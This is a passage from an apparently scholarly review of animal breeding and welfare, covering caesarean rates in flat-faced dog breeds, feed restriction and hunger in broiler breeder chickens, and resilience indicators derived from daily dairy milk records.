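Emergency records avoid that problem, but out-of-hours clinics miss the caesareans that owners schedule for ordinary working hours, as RCVS Knowledge's *Canine dystocia in 50 UK first opinion emergency care veterinary practices* points out. O'Neill, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Canine dystocia in 50 UK first-opinion emergency care veterinary practices*, found 701 difficult births among 18,758 unspayed female dogs. Vets operated in 341 of these cases and recorded none of them as planned. Flat-faced bitches had surgery in 57% of difficult births, compared with 47% for other dogs. This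 modest gap understates the difference between the breeds because it leaves out how often each kind of dog has a difficult birth.

A later survey asked owners whether their bitches had ever needed help. According to *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*, 48% of the bulldogs and 52% of the French bulldogs that had bred had delivered every litter unaided. Each of the three sources counts something different:

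| | Litters born by caesarean, breed clubs | Difficult births ending in caesarean, emergency clinics | Mothers with at least one caesarean, owner survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston terrier | 92.3% | 44.4% (4 of 9) | Not included |
| Bulldog | 86.1% | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 42.5% |
| French bulldog | 81.3% | 67.9% (19 of 28) | 43.0% |

If vets delivered more than 80% of litters by caesarean in both populations, far fewer than half of the bulldogs in the owner survey could have had only natural births. Perhaps breed club members plan more operations than other owners. The owner survey may also be too favourable, since a bitch that died giving birth would probably not appear in it. Neither source gives a reliable figure for how many of these dogs need surgery.

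Difficult births also have causes other than a mismatch in size. Of the 260 cases in which the emergency vets recorded a cause, 31% involved puppies too large for the mother and 35% involved puppies in a bad position. In at least another quarter, the uterus was not contracting properly.

### What a caesarean rate measures

A breed's caesarean rate combines three things:

caesarean rate = need × access + (1 − need) × choice

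Need is the share of births that would fail without surgery. Access is the share of those births that get it. Choice is the share of the remaining births in which the owner or vet chooses surgery anyway. Invented figures show how badly the rate can mislead:

| | Need | Access | Choice | Caesarean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 24% |
| Breed A, ten years later | 40% | 90% | 0% | 36% |
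| Breed B | 15% | 95% | 30% | 40% |

Breed A's rate rises by half without any change in the dogs. Breed B has the highest rate and the least need.

Access to caesareans depends partly on money. In the British emergency clinics, owners had five bitches put down because they worried about the cost of a recommended caesarean. Insured bitches had 2.5 times the odds of surgery as uninsured ones, although with only 26 insured dogs the true figure could be anywhere from 1.04 to 6.04. Caesarean rates from insurance records may therefore be higher than rates for dogs in general, even if insured dogs are no less able to give birth naturally.

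Owners' choices also complicate comparisons between breeds. The questionnaire study *Incidence and concomitant factors of cesarean sections in the bitch* found caesarean rates from 4.8% in Gordon setters to 51.6% in Norwich terriers. A gap this wide probably reflects some difference in need, but the rates alone can't show how much, because owners may plan surgery for a bitch that might have given birth without it. They have a reason to plan it because, according to Veterinary Practice's *Can elective caesarean sections be utilised to improve puppy survival?*, complications are more likely in emergency caesareans, and there is some evidence that more puppies survive planned ones.

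Nearly all Belgian Blue caesareans are planned, but many are still necessary because the cow could not give birth without one. To estimate how many are necessary, researchers would have to let suitable mothers go into labour under close supervision, with a vet ready to operate, and count how many give birth without surgery. Dutch breeders who measure a cow's pelvis before deciding how she should calve are doing something close to this.

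### Whether more dogs need surgery than before

Secher, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Increased use of caesarean sections in pedigree dogs*, followed 35,121 litters in the Danish Kennel Club from 2013 to 2022. The caesarean rate across all breeds rose until 2020 and then levelled off, staying between 12.7% and 15.5% throughout the period. In flat-faced breeds it was between 37.6% and 40.1%. The overall rate can rise without a rise in any breed's own rate if flat-faced dogs make up a growing share of litters.

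A single breed avoids this complication. Schrank, Sozzi and Mollo (2022), in *Prevalence of cesarean sections in swiss Bernese Mountain Dogs (2001–2020)*, studied 1,127 litters of a breed with a normal muzzle. Grouping their yearly counts gives:

| Years | Litters | Caesareans | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 164 | 41 | 25% |
| 2006–2010 | 369 | 91 | 25% |
| 2011–2015 | 313 | 81 | 26% |
| 2016–2020 | 281 | 130 | 46% |

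The caesarean rate jumped from 27% in 2015 to 47% in 2016. The average mother is almost four years old, so the breed's genes cannot change that much in a year. Planned surgery does not explain the jump either, because the last five years had about 59 more caesareans than expected from the earlier rate, and breeders declared only 23 planned operations in the entire 20 years. More likely, breeders and vets became quicker to operate once labour had begun, or the club's records changed. A slow genetic decline could also be under way, but it can't be detected from these figures.

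The same records show that some bitches are bred again after a caesarean. Of the 209 litters from bitches with an earlier caesarean, 59% also needed one, compared with 24% of all other litters. The repeated operations could reflect the mother's anatomy, her age or a vet's caution after the first operation. The surgery seldom ends a bitch's ability to breed. *Parameters in Canines After Cesarean Sections* cites a study by Conze and colleagues that found a fertility rate of 100% in 55 bitches in the two years after a caesarean.

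Some owners take the mother out of breeding. In the British emergency clinics, vets spayed the bitch during 31% of caesareans. Her surviving puppies can still breed, so spaying restores only part of the selection that the caesarean removed.

### Limits on repeated caesareans

According to the British Veterinary Association's *Reporting caesarean sections is key to protecting pedigree dog health and welfare*, the UK Kennel Club does not register further litters from a bitch that has had two by caesarean, barring exceptional circumstances. It registers no more than four litters from any bitch. Breeders who want to register another litter have a reason not to report a caesarean, so the club checks their accounts against vets' reports.

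Secher and colleagues report that Danish law now limits the number of caesareans per bitch. The Swiss Bernese club had no such limit at the time of Schrank and colleagues' study, and neither did the international federation to which many national kennel clubs belong. Dutch rules from 2019 prohibit breeding from dogs whose muzzle is less than 30% as long as their skull.

A limit of two operations would have made little difference to the Swiss dogs. Of the 401 bitches, 27 had three or four caesareans. Ending breeding from these bitches after their second would have prevented 32 of the 343 operations, along with any later natural births. Daughters born by a first or second caesarean could still breed under the same limit.

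## Feed restriction in broiler breeding flocks

Broiler breeders, the parents of meat chickens, need support every day, whereas a Belgian Blue cow needs surgery once per calf. The breeders carry the genes for the appetite and fast growth that companies want in broilers, but they have to live for 60 to 70 weeks, compared with six to eight for a broiler, according to *The effect of feed and water provision strategies*. If they ate as much as they wanted, they would become too heavy to stay healthy and breed well, so farmers ration their feed.

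### Old and new chickens on old and new feed

Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi (2003), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers*, measured how much of the broiler's growth is genetic. They raised a strain that nobody had selected since 1957 beside Ross 308 broilers of 2001, and tested both strains on a typical diet of each period. These were the average weights at 42 days:

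| | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 strain | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

Each column compares the two strains on the same feed, and each row compares the two feeds within one strain. The modern birds weighed 3.9 times as much as the old strain on the old diet and 4.6 times as much on the new one. The new diet added only 7% to the weight of the old strain and 26% to that of the modern one. Genes therefore account for most of the fivefold increase, although the modern birds also gained far more from the better feed. Few birds of either strain died, but mortality was about twice as high in the modern strain.

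Zuidhof's team at the University of Alberta added a strain unselected since 1978 and fed all the birds the same modern diet. At 56 days, the 1957 strain averaged 905 g, the 1978 strain about 1.8 kg and a 2005 commercial broiler about 4.2 kg. Unselected lines can change by chance, but hardly enough to explain a gap this wide.

### From free feeding to a ration

*Effects of different feeding strategies on behavior and performance* (Van Emous, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Ross 308 broiler can reach 2.3 kg in 35 days. According to *Effect of early photostimulation at 15-weeks of age and everyday spin feeding*, the target for a broiler breeder hen is only 2.1 kg at 20 to 22 weeks, when farmers give her more hours of light each day so that she starts laying. She must therefore take about four times as long as a broiler to reach a slightly lower weight.

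Breeding companies publish a target weight for each age, and farmers weigh birds regularly and adjust the ration to keep the flock on target. *Food restriction reduces neurogenesis in the avian hippocampal formation* gives the rations from a 2007 Ross 308 manual. Chicks eat freely for the first week, then move in steps to rations of 44 g a day at six weeks and 58 g at twelve. During rearing, broiler breeders get as little as 20 to 25% of what they would eat freely, according to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, a 2026 opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Once hens start to lay, farmers raise the ration to support peak egg production, then gradually reduce it.

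European farmers usually give pullets (young hens) one meal a day. In the United States and Asia, many farmers withhold feed on some days, either on alternate days or on two or three days a week. On feeding days they can then give larger portions, which last long enough for weaker birds to eat after the dominant ones have finished.

Carney, Anthony and colleagues, in *Evolution of maternal feed restriction practices over 60 years of selection*, compared strains from 1957, 1978, 1995 and 2015 as breeding birds. Van Emous and colleagues give the cut in feed needed to keep each strain at its target weight:

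| Strain | Feed restriction |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 1% |
| 1978 | 43% |
| 1995 | 70% |
| 2015 | 75% |

The 1957 birds stayed on target while eating almost as much as they liked. The later strains needed ever tighter rations.

Van Emous and colleagues, some of whom work for Aviagen, object that these percentages exaggerate the restriction. The percentages come from comparing a rationed pullet with a freely fed one of the same age, which eats more partly because she is much heavier. In a hypothetical example, a rationed pullet gets 58 g a day, a freely fed pullet of the same age eats 200 g, and a freely fed bird of the same weight eats 110 g. The restriction is then 71% by age but 47% by weight. For modern pullets, they cite an estimate of 47%, based on energy and birds of equal weight. The objection casts more doubt on the size of the increase since 1957 than on its direction, because the same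 method gave all four figures.

### What the ration prevents

Broiler breeders become obese if they can eat as much as they want. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, an opinion for EFSA (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), lists lameness, death and poor fertility among the consequences. Overfed birds are also at risk of heart disease, abnormal leg bone growth and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen.

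An overfed broiler breeder hen can ovulate more but produce fewer chicks. Her ovary normally holds yolks at different stages of growth and releases them one at a time. When she is overfed, several can ripen and be released together, producing double-yolked or badly shelled eggs that rarely hatch. *Feed restriction* reports that rationing controls multiple ovulation in broiler breeders and ducks but not in turkeys. People who breed turkeys therefore have less reason to ration their hens, although they have also selected strongly for growth.

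Free feeding harms these birds, but the usual ration is not necessarily the best one. Nielsen and colleagues cite trials in which pullets on a growth curve 10% above the usual one were less motivated to feed and later produced better. The recommended weights have changed little in 50 years, but the birds have become leaner. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* estimates that breeders' body fat has fallen by about half over 30 years. Zukiwsky (2021) suggests that some hens may now get too little feed to build the body reserves they need for a high rate of lay, even when they exceed the recommended weight. Part of the restriction may therefore be unnecessary, or even harmful to egg production.

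### How hungry the birds are

Rationed birds peck repeatedly at empty feeders and other objects, pace, and drink excessively. Nielsen and colleagues treat these behaviours as signs of prolonged hunger, partly because they become less common when farmers feed the birds more.

Researchers can also measure how hard a bird will work for food, for example by pecking a key. But the sight, smell and taste of the reward may make the bird want to eat. To avoid this, Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, offered broiler breeders a platform covered in wood shavings, with no food on it. The birds, which were fed about a third of what they would freely eat, crossed water to forage there. This is good evidence of a strong urge to search for food, but it doesn't show how much of that urge would remain in a well-fed bird, since chickens also like to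 scratch and forage when they are not hungry.

Physiological measures are also hard to interpret. Rationed birds have more of the stress hormone corticosterone, but the hormone also rises during fasting and may reflect changes in metabolism more than distress. Gene activity in the brain is more specific to appetite. Nielsen and colleagues describe work in which two genes that promote eating were more active in rationed birds than in freely fed birds, and one that suppresses eating was less active.

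In the neurogenesis study, twelve hens stayed on the standard ration and twelve others ate freely from six weeks of age. At twelve weeks, the rationed hens had fewer new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and the response to stress. Six weeks of free feeding would also have made the other hens much heavier, so the difference can't be attributed to hunger alone.

Researchers disagree most about what would satisfy broiler breeders' hunger. A bulky, low-energy diet fills the gut and keeps the birds eating for longer, but Dawkins and Layton point out in *Breeding for better welfare* that "metabolic hunger" may persist if a bird still gets less energy than its body demands. A bird on a bulky diet could then stop pecking at the feeder and still be hungry. Few dispute that the standard ration leaves the birds hungry, but researchers have no agreed way to tell when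 the hunger has gone.

### The broiler breeder paradox

*The Broiler Breeder Paradox* (Decuypere, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2010) describes two linked conflicts. Selection for muscle growth reduces the parents' health and ability to reproduce. Rationing restores both, but leaves the birds hungry and stressed. A farmer with fast-growing stock can adjust the amount of feed to reduce either harm, but not to avoid both.

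Rationing differs from most of the other supports because it makes a hen less comfortable while protecting her health and egg output. By contrast, a fan makes a hot cow both more comfortable and more productive. Rationing also saves money on feed, and Nielsen and colleagues suspect that some farmers restrict their birds partly for that reason. Farmers who pay for cooling or surgery have a financial reason to want animals that need less of it, but rationing feed gives farmers no financial reason to want birds that need less rationing.

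### Why selection misses the cost

Neeteson and colleagues explain that poultry breeders originally chose birds by their weight early in life, which let them produce new generations quickly. A large appetite is an advantage at that age because it helps a bird grow. The harm comes months later, when the birds are parents, and by then farmers control how much they eat.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that chicks from family A weigh 2.4 kg at five weeks and chicks from family B weigh 2.2 kg. If the hens ate freely, those from family A would produce 60 chicks each and those from family B 110. On a ration, both produce 140. Family A's smaller number of offspring under free feeding would slow selection for growth. A company that rations its hens sees only that A's chicks are heavier, so it chooses A. Rationing can therefore remove a limit on selection.

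Companies select for egg production, mainly in the lines that supply the mothers of broilers, and this can keep egg numbers high. But if the records come from rationed hens, companies can't use them to tell which families would still breed well if they ate freely.

Broiler breeders meet the tests for masking better than most of the other animals described so far. The weakness appears when farmers stop rationing feed, and it differs between strains under the same management. The restriction needed to hold a bird to its target weight has also grown since 1957. The only gap in the evidence is that the amount of restriction measures excess growth, not the loss of eggs or lives. Researchers could measure that loss directly by feeding all four strains freely through a full laying period and counting chicks and deaths.

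### Bulky diets and individual feeding

Van Emous and colleagues tested bulky diets on 3,200 Ross 308 pullets in 16 pens. They diluted the feed by 20% or 30% with wheat straw pellets and adjusted rations so that all groups followed the same weight curve. At 30% dilution, a 58 g ration becomes about 83 g with the same energy. One group ate the standard diet and another ate the 20% diluted diet, both in one meal a day. Two more groups ate the 20% or 30% diluted diet in two meals a day.

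Pullets fed twice a day pecked less at objects and each other, and their weights were more uniform. Fewer died than in the group fed the 20% diluted diet once a day. The researchers also tested the birds three hours after a meal by putting unfamiliar feeders in the pens for two minutes. Pullets on diluted diets approached less eagerly and ate less. This suggests they were less hungry, though a fuller gut could have had the same effect without meeting their need for energy.

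Nielsen and colleagues conclude that diets with at least 10% insoluble fibre, such as that in oat hulls, reduce hunger without harming the birds in other ways. Soluble fibre, by contrast, can make the birds feel ill and wet their litter. Nielsen and colleagues also advise against calcium propionate, an appetite suppressant that birds learn to avoid, apparently because it makes them feel sick. No diet they reviewed eliminated hunger while keeping the birds at their target weight.

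Precision feeding controls each bird's ration separately, using a station that weighs the bird and lets it eat only if it is below its target weight. *Precision feeding and precision nutrition* describes a trial in which this improved feed efficiency by 4.6% and reduced weight variation within the flock to less than 2%. The equipment is expensive, and the birds still want more feed. In a 2018 trial by Zuidhof, birds that received ten small meals a day visited the station another 51 times without being fed. Nielsen and colleagues cite work in which precision-fed birds were less motivated to feed than birds on a skip-a-day schedule, but more aggressive. Precision feeding can't remove hunger caused by the target weights themselves.

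### Dwarf mothers and slower growth

Breeders can also use dwarf mothers, as Decuypere and colleagues propose. These hens reproduce fairly well while eating freely. The usual dwarf gene is recessive and sits on a sex chromosome. A hen has only one copy of that chromosome, so a single dwarf gene keeps her small. If she mates with a normal male, her daughters inherit only his normal gene and her sons inherit one of each, so the chicks grow to nearly normal size.

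*Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* lists two dwarf hens already on sale, the Colour Mini and F15 from the breeding company Hubbard. According to Nielsen and colleagues, dwarf hens of slower-growing crosses need no feed restriction while they lay, though they may still need it during rearing. Their mates are normal-sized, so the males may need rationing even when the hens do not. The dwarf gene also masks the effects of the hen's other genes for growth. If breeders kept selecting her line for faster-growing chicks, even dwarf hens might eventually need tighter rations.

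Slower-growing broilers address the cause more directly, because their parents have less excess growth to restrain. EFSA's experts strongly recommend them and want broilers to gain no more than 50 g a day. A Ross 308 that reaches 2.3 kg in 35 days gains about 65 g a day. But the 1978 strain in the Alberta trial gained just over 30 g a day and still needed a 43% feed restriction to stay at its target weight as a breeding bird. EFSA's limit would ease rationing but probably not end it, unless the hens could breed well at a higher weight.

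For farmers who keep fast-growing stock, Nielsen and colleagues recommend giving at least 10% more feed than current guidelines allow, combined with bulky diets and other measures. With 10% more feed, a pullet that gets 25% of what she would eat freely would still get only 27.5%. They also advise against skip-a-day feeding because of growing evidence that it harms health and production, although some trials found that skip-a-day feeding reduced hunger. In the long term, they recommend choosing birds and diets that make restriction unnecessary. EFSA notes in its plain-language summary of the opinion (*PLS*) that data on the alternatives were limited.

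European farming, poultry meat and breeding organisations rejected the advice. FeedNavigator's *EU farming organizations aghast at EFSA broiler and hen welfare recommendations* (2023) reports their joint warning that applying EFSA's recommendations as written would destroy most of the European poultry sector. The warning covered the whole package for broilers and laying hens, including an end to cages, so it does not show what changing only the feeding of broiler parents would cost. Slower-growing broilers need more time and usually more feed to reach the same weight, but Nielsen and colleagues note that Dutch producers have already moved part of the market to these birds.

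## Measuring resilience from daily records

Nobody lists everything that upsets a dairy cow in a year, such as spoiled silage, a breakdown of the milking robot or an infection too mild to diagnose. But every day, milking robots record how much milk each cow gives, and electronic feeders record how much pigs and lambs eat. Most disturbances make an animal produce or eat less for a while, so researchers can see the dip and the recovery in these records without knowing the cause.

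Researchers use daily records to measure resilience. *Opportunities to Improve Resilience in Animal Breeding Programs* (Berghof, Poppe and Mulder, 2019) defines resilience as an animal's capacity either to be little affected by disturbances or to return quickly to its earlier state. The method comes from ecology. *Genetic improvement of resilience in dairy cattle using longitudinal data* (Poppe, 2022) illustrates it with a ball in a cup. In a deep cup, a push moves the ball only slightly and it soon rolls back. In a shallow cup, the same push moves it further and it returns slowly, so another push may come before it has settled. A less resilient cow is like the ball in the shallow cup. Her milk yield should swing more widely, and a bad day should more often follow another bad day.

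### From milk yield to deviations

A cow's yield normally rises after calving and then declines for months, so researchers must first estimate what she would have given each day if nothing had gone wrong. Poppe's preferred method fits this curve to each cow's records, where t is the number of days since calving:

expected yield = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃t³ + b₄t⁴

An ordinary fitted curve runs through the middle of the data, so a long dip pulls the curve down and the dip looks shallower than it was. Poppe used quantile regression to fit a higher curve, with about 70% of the days below it, which reduces the influence of the worst days. Poppe also tried a 21-day moving average, but this can fall during a long dip and hide part of the dip.

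The deviation is the observed yield minus the expected yield. Poppe left out the first and last ten days of each lactation, where the curves fitted badly.

### Variance, autocorrelation and skewness

Berghof and colleagues propose three ways to summarise the deviations. With d_t for the deviation on day t, d̄ for the average deviation and n for the number of days, they are:

log variance = ln[Σ(d_t − d̄)² / (n − 1)]

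lag-one autocorrelation = Σ(d_t − d̄)(d_t₊₁ − d̄) / Σ(d_t − d̄)²

skewness = [Σ(d_t − d̄)³ / n] / [Σ(d_t − d̄)² / n]^1.5

The variance measures how large the daily deviations are. Deep dips and long dips both raise it, so a high variance could come from either. Researchers take its logarithm because a few cows have extremely large variances. The autocorrelation measures how closely each day's deviation resembles the next. It is near 0 if a cow recovers at once, near 1 if she recovers slowly, and negative if she overshoots. Skewness is negative when the largest deviations are mostly drops.

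Here are twelve days of milk, in kilograms, from two invented cows. The expected yield is 30 kg a day for cow A and 32 kg for cow B.

- Cow A: 31, 31, 29, 29, 31, 31, 29, 29, 31, 31, 29, 29
- Cow B: 32, 32, 32, 30, 26, 24, 26, 30, 32, 32, 32, 32

| | Cow A | Cow B |
|---|---|---|
| Average yield | 30 kg | 30 kg |
| Variance of deviations | 1.09 | 8.73 |
| Log variance | 0.09 | 2.17 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.08 | 0.71 |
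| Skewness | 0 | −1.06 |

The averages are equal, but all three indicators reflect cow B's five-day dip. If her five low days had been separated by normal days, the variance and skewness would be the same but the autocorrelation would be negative.

Variance and autocorrelation treat unusually good days like bad ones, so a cow that makes up for an illness by briefly giving extra milk looks less resilient. Skewness distinguishes good days from bad, but because it cubes the deviations, one faulty reading can dominate it. Berghof and colleagues list the slope of a reaction norm as a fourth indicator, for disturbances that researchers can measure directly.

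In a 2021 follow-up, Poppe checked the indicators against a heat wave and against days when whole herds gave less milk. Variance was genetically correlated with the amount of milk lost, and autocorrelation with the speed of recovery, as the theory predicts.

### Steady milk and good health

Elgersma and colleagues (2018), in *Fluctuations in milk yield are heritable*, studied several measures of fluctuation, including the variance of raw daily yield. Wageningen University & Research's *Variance of milk production is a promising new trait to increase resilience* (2018) reports that this variance was heritable and genetically associated with longevity, mastitis (an udder infection) and ketosis (a metabolic disorder). But a cow whose yield falls steadily from 40 to 20 kg over a lactation has a large variance without any dips. In a 2020 study of 198,754 Dutch cows in their first lactation, Poppe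 found a genetic correlation of at most 0.45 between the variance of raw yield and the variance of deviations from the lactation curve, so the two are largely different traits.

The log variance of the deviations had a heritability of 0.20 to 0.24, depending on how Poppe fitted the curve. The figures were 0.08 to 0.10 for autocorrelation and only 0.01 to 0.02 for skewness, which gives breeders very little to select on. Among cows with the same milk yield, a lower log variance went with better health and a longer life:

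| Trait | Genetic correlation with log variance |
|---|---|
| Longevity | −0.28 to −0.34 |
| Resistance to ketosis | −0.27 to −0.33 |
| Udder health | −0.22 to −0.32 |
| Fertility | −0.06 to −0.17 |

Genetically steadier cows also carried more body fat, which fits the idea that fat reserves help an animal through a bad week. Correlations with autocorrelation and skewness were weak or in the opposite direction to that expected.

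Whether low variance indicates good health depends on what is recorded. When Poppe applied the same calculation to cows' daily step counts, lower variance was genetically associated with worse health.

### Why low variance can mean low yield

The comparison at equal yield matters because high-yielding cows have more milk to lose, as with heat losses measured in kilograms. Suppose one cow normally gives 40 kg a day and another 20 kg, and an illness cuts both yields by a quarter. The first cow's deviations are twice as large, so her variance is four times as large and her log variance is 1.39 higher. That difference is more than twice the standard deviation of log variance in Poppe's data, which was about 0.57, so the first cow would look far less resilient.

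In *Breeding for resilience in dairy cows using daily milk yield recording*, Poppe, Mulder and Veerkamp estimated the genetic correlation between log variance and average yield at 0.75 to 0.79. A breeder who selected for low variance alone would therefore tend to choose low producers.

The simplest remedy is to express each deviation as a share of the expected yield, as in *Potential for quantifying general environmental resilience of dairy cattle in sub-Saharan Africa*:

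standardised deviation = (observed yield − expected yield) / expected yield

Both cows in the example then have deviations of −0.25 while ill, and the same variance. *Genetic analysis of daily milk yield variability in Holstein* compared absolute and relative measures of day-to-day variability. The absolute measures had genetic correlations of 0.61 and 0.68 with yield, but the relative measure had a correlation of 0.13, which was indistinguishable from zero.

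Keßler, Zölch and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping genes for resilient dairy cows*, standardise differently, expressing each day's milk as a percentage of the cow's total for the lactation and taking the variance of those percentages. This removes the effect of total yield but not the effect of the lactation curve's shape, so a slow decline in yield after the peak improves a cow's score.

Poppe instead kept the absolute deviations and adjusted their correlations with other traits for milk yield. If V is log variance, H is a trait such as longevity and M is milk yield, the correlation at equal yield is:

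(r_VH − r_VM × r_HM) / √[(1 − r_VM²)(1 − r_HM²)]

Adjusting for yield can change the conclusion. Suppose that in a hypothetical herd, log variance has a correlation of 0.75 with yield and 0 with longevity, while longevity has a correlation of 0.30 with yield because farmers keep their best producers. At equal yield, the correlation between log variance and longevity becomes −0.36. The unadjusted data hid this negative correlation because high-yielding cows fluctuate more but are less likely to be culled.

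Something similar may explain a puzzling result from the Czech Republic. *Genetic Evaluation of Resilience Indicators in Holstein Cows* (Kašná, Zavadilová and Vařeka, 2025) analysed 3,080 cows between days 50 and 150 of lactation without adjusting for yield. Heritability ranged from 0.02 for skewness to 0.13 for log variance. Bulls whose daughters had steadier yields also tended to pass on better fertility and resistance to mastitis, but lower yield and a worse score on the national longevity index. That index combines longevity with fertility, body shape and other traits, so it is a poor test of how long cows with steady yields live.

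Adjusting for yield makes sense when a breeder is choosing between bulls, but it is less helpful for judging whether selection for yield has damaged resilience. If higher yield makes cows more fragile, comparing cows at equal yield hides part of the harm that researchers want to find. Standardised deviations are better for that purpose because they would still show whether high-yielding cows lose a larger share of their milk.

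Keßler and colleagues also looked for the genes involved, using data from 5,703 cows of three breeds on 48 German farms. The strongest signals were on chromosome 14 for the variance of deviations and on chromosome 5 for the variance of relative yield. Autocorrelation had signals on chromosomes 2 and 8. Many genes of small effect seem to contribute to each indicator, so breeders can't fix resilience by selecting for a single variant. Heritabilities were mostly 0.10 to 0.15 for the variance of deviations and 0.04 to 0.20 for the variance of relative yield. Estimates for autocorrelation were lower and rarely statistically significant.

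### When nothing has gone wrong

A cow can have a flat record because she copes well or because nothing happened to her. *Indicating resilience or reflecting disease?* compared fluctuations in the records of 414 cows between days 10 and 30 with their cases of mastitis. The fluctuations reflected mastitis that cows already had, but in healthy cows they did not indicate resilience to later mastitis. This makes the genetic correlation between variance and udder health weaker evidence that variance measures resilience, since mastitis itself causes dips. Variance could still be useful as a cheap record of disease.

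Chance matters less for bulls than for individual cows. A bull may have hundreds of daughters in different herds, and they should face about as many disturbances as other bulls' daughters, unless he passes on susceptibility.

Researchers can also look for times when a whole group was under stress. Guinan, Fourdraine and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic parameters for alternative resilience phenotypes in Holstein cows*, searched US herds for periods when a pen's average yield was at least 5% below expectation for at least five days. They then measured how much each cow in the pen lost:

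change in yield (%) = 100 × average deviation / average expected yield

The 34,044 cows lost an average of 8.8%. The loss over the whole period had a heritability of 0.04. Losses on single days were less heritable, down to 0.004 on the last day. These heritabilities are far below those for the variance over a lactation, probably in part because each cow contributed only one event, lasting 6.7 days on average, which left few days for random variation to even out.

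A low heritability doesn't rule out selection if bulls have many daughters. The standard formula for half-sisters gives a bull with 100 daughters, each with one record, a reliability of about 0.84 when the heritability is 0.20, 0.50 when it is 0.04 and 0.09 when it is 0.004. The whole-period measure is therefore usable for such bulls, but the last-day measure is close to useless.

Guinan and colleagues found only a weak negative genetic correlation (−0.13, standard error 0.09) between milk yield and the ability to keep producing during these events. They call the variance over a whole lactation "lactation consistency" and use "resilience" only for the response to an identified disturbance. They acknowledge that there is no gold standard for resilience against which to check either measure.

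Garcia-Baccino, Marie-Etancelin and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of unrecorded environmental challenges in high-frequency recorded traits*, estimated which days were stressful from the feed intake of 951 young rams, recorded by electronic feeders over eight-week tests. On a stressful day some lambs eat much less while others hardly change, so intake varies more between animals. The researchers used that variation, relative to average intake, to estimate the probability that each of 438 days had been stressful. They then fitted reaction norms to see how each lamb's intake changed as that probability rose. The genetic correlation between general intake and the response to stress was −0.46, so lambs bred for a large appetite would tend to cut their intake more on stressful days, though the estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.21).

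### Good care also smooths the record

Suppose that without treatment, mastitis would reduce one cow's milk yield for ten days and another's for three. If a vet treats both on the first day and both recover in three days, their records look the same, and a resilience measure based on those records won't show that the first cow is more fragile.

Poppe found that variance and autocorrelation differed considerably between herds, which suggests that management affects them. Comparing cows within herds, as in the heat studies, removes that effect, but it can't detect differences that good care has eliminated. The feeding records of boars in healthy nucleus herds probably had the same limitation.

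Some of the most fragile animals are also missing from the data. Poppe required at least 50 daily records per cow, and Keßler and colleagues excluded lactations with records for less than half the period they studied. A cow that falls ill and dies soon after calving therefore never counts as unstable. Researchers could estimate how much fragility is hidden by support if they linked the milk records to treatment records, or estimated breeding values separately in herds with a lot of support and herds with little.

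### The first national breeding values

One national evaluation had adopted these indicators by late 2026. CRV, a Dutch and Flemish cattle breeding cooperative, introduced breeding values for resilience in April 2024, and *Indexen tonen verschil in veerkracht* reports that they cover 4,500 bulls. *Breeding for resilience in the Netherlands and Flanders* (Meijer, 2023) describes the evaluation, which uses 3.4 million lactations from 6,700 herds. The evaluation converts log variance into a score called "stability" and autocorrelation into one called "recovery", and higher scores are better for both.

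With records from milking robots, the heritability was 0.06 to 0.09 for stability and 0.04 to 0.07 for recovery. Stability is much less heritable here than log variance was in Poppe's study, probably in part because the evaluation adjusts each record for the cow's milk yield, which is itself highly heritable. Meijer gives these genetic correlations with other traits:

| | Stability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
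| Udder health | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Ketosis resistance | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Longevity | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Fertility | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Milk production | −0.36 | −0.14 |

Stability has three times the weight of recovery in the combined index. Koopman (2024), in *Fokken op veerkracht haalt koeien uit de dip*, reports that daughters of bulls that score 92 average 4.2 dips per lactation, lasting 11.5 days each, while daughters of bulls that score 108 average 3.2 dips of 9.7 days. In a herd averaging 30 kg a day, the difference is nearly 130 kg of milk per lactation, or 1 to 2% of the total. Existing breeding values, mainly for health, already explain about 55% of the genetic variation in resilience, so the new index partly repeats information breeders already had.

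Holsteins have the lowest average of the nine breeds Koopman lists, at 99.2, compared with 107.3 for Jerseys. Yet Meijer reports that the resilience of Holstein bulls has improved genetically since 2005, even before anyone selected for it directly. Meijer credits selection for health traits, which outweighed resilience's negative correlation with milk yield. The trend is evidence against a continuing genetic decline in Dutch Holsteins, at least at a given yield and with the care Dutch farmers provide. It doesn't show whether resilience fell in the decades before 2005, when breeders selected more narrowly for milk.

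Other countries have made less progress or give less detail about their evaluations. *Genomic breeding values for resilience indicators in Holstein cattle* (Kašná, Zavadilová and Žáková, 2024) describes a certified Czech method for calculating such breeding values, not a routine evaluation. Genome BC, a Canadian research funder, lists "resilience traits" in Canada's national evaluation without specifying whether they use daily milk records. In the United States, CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Changes* (2026) announced new traits for reproduction and calf health, but none based on fluctuations in milk yield.

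## Making robustness a breeding goal

A breeding value for resilience has no effect until breeders weight it against milk, growth or eggs. To set that weight, they have to decide what kind of hardiness they want and what it is worth. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Knap's *Breeding robust pigs* (2005), written at the pig breeding company PIC. At the time, pig production was moving to hotter climates and to more intensive or limiting conditions, while feeding and management often failed to keep up with the pigs' genetic change.

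Knap defined a robust animal as one with high production potential and enough resilience to express it without problems in a wide variety of conditions. A hardy pig that grows slowly isn't robust by this definition, nor is a fast-growing pig that thrives only in the best barns. Rauw and Gomez-Raya stress the words "without problems". A cow whose health suffers because she keeps up her milk yield in poor conditions isn't robust.

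### Disagreement about the definition

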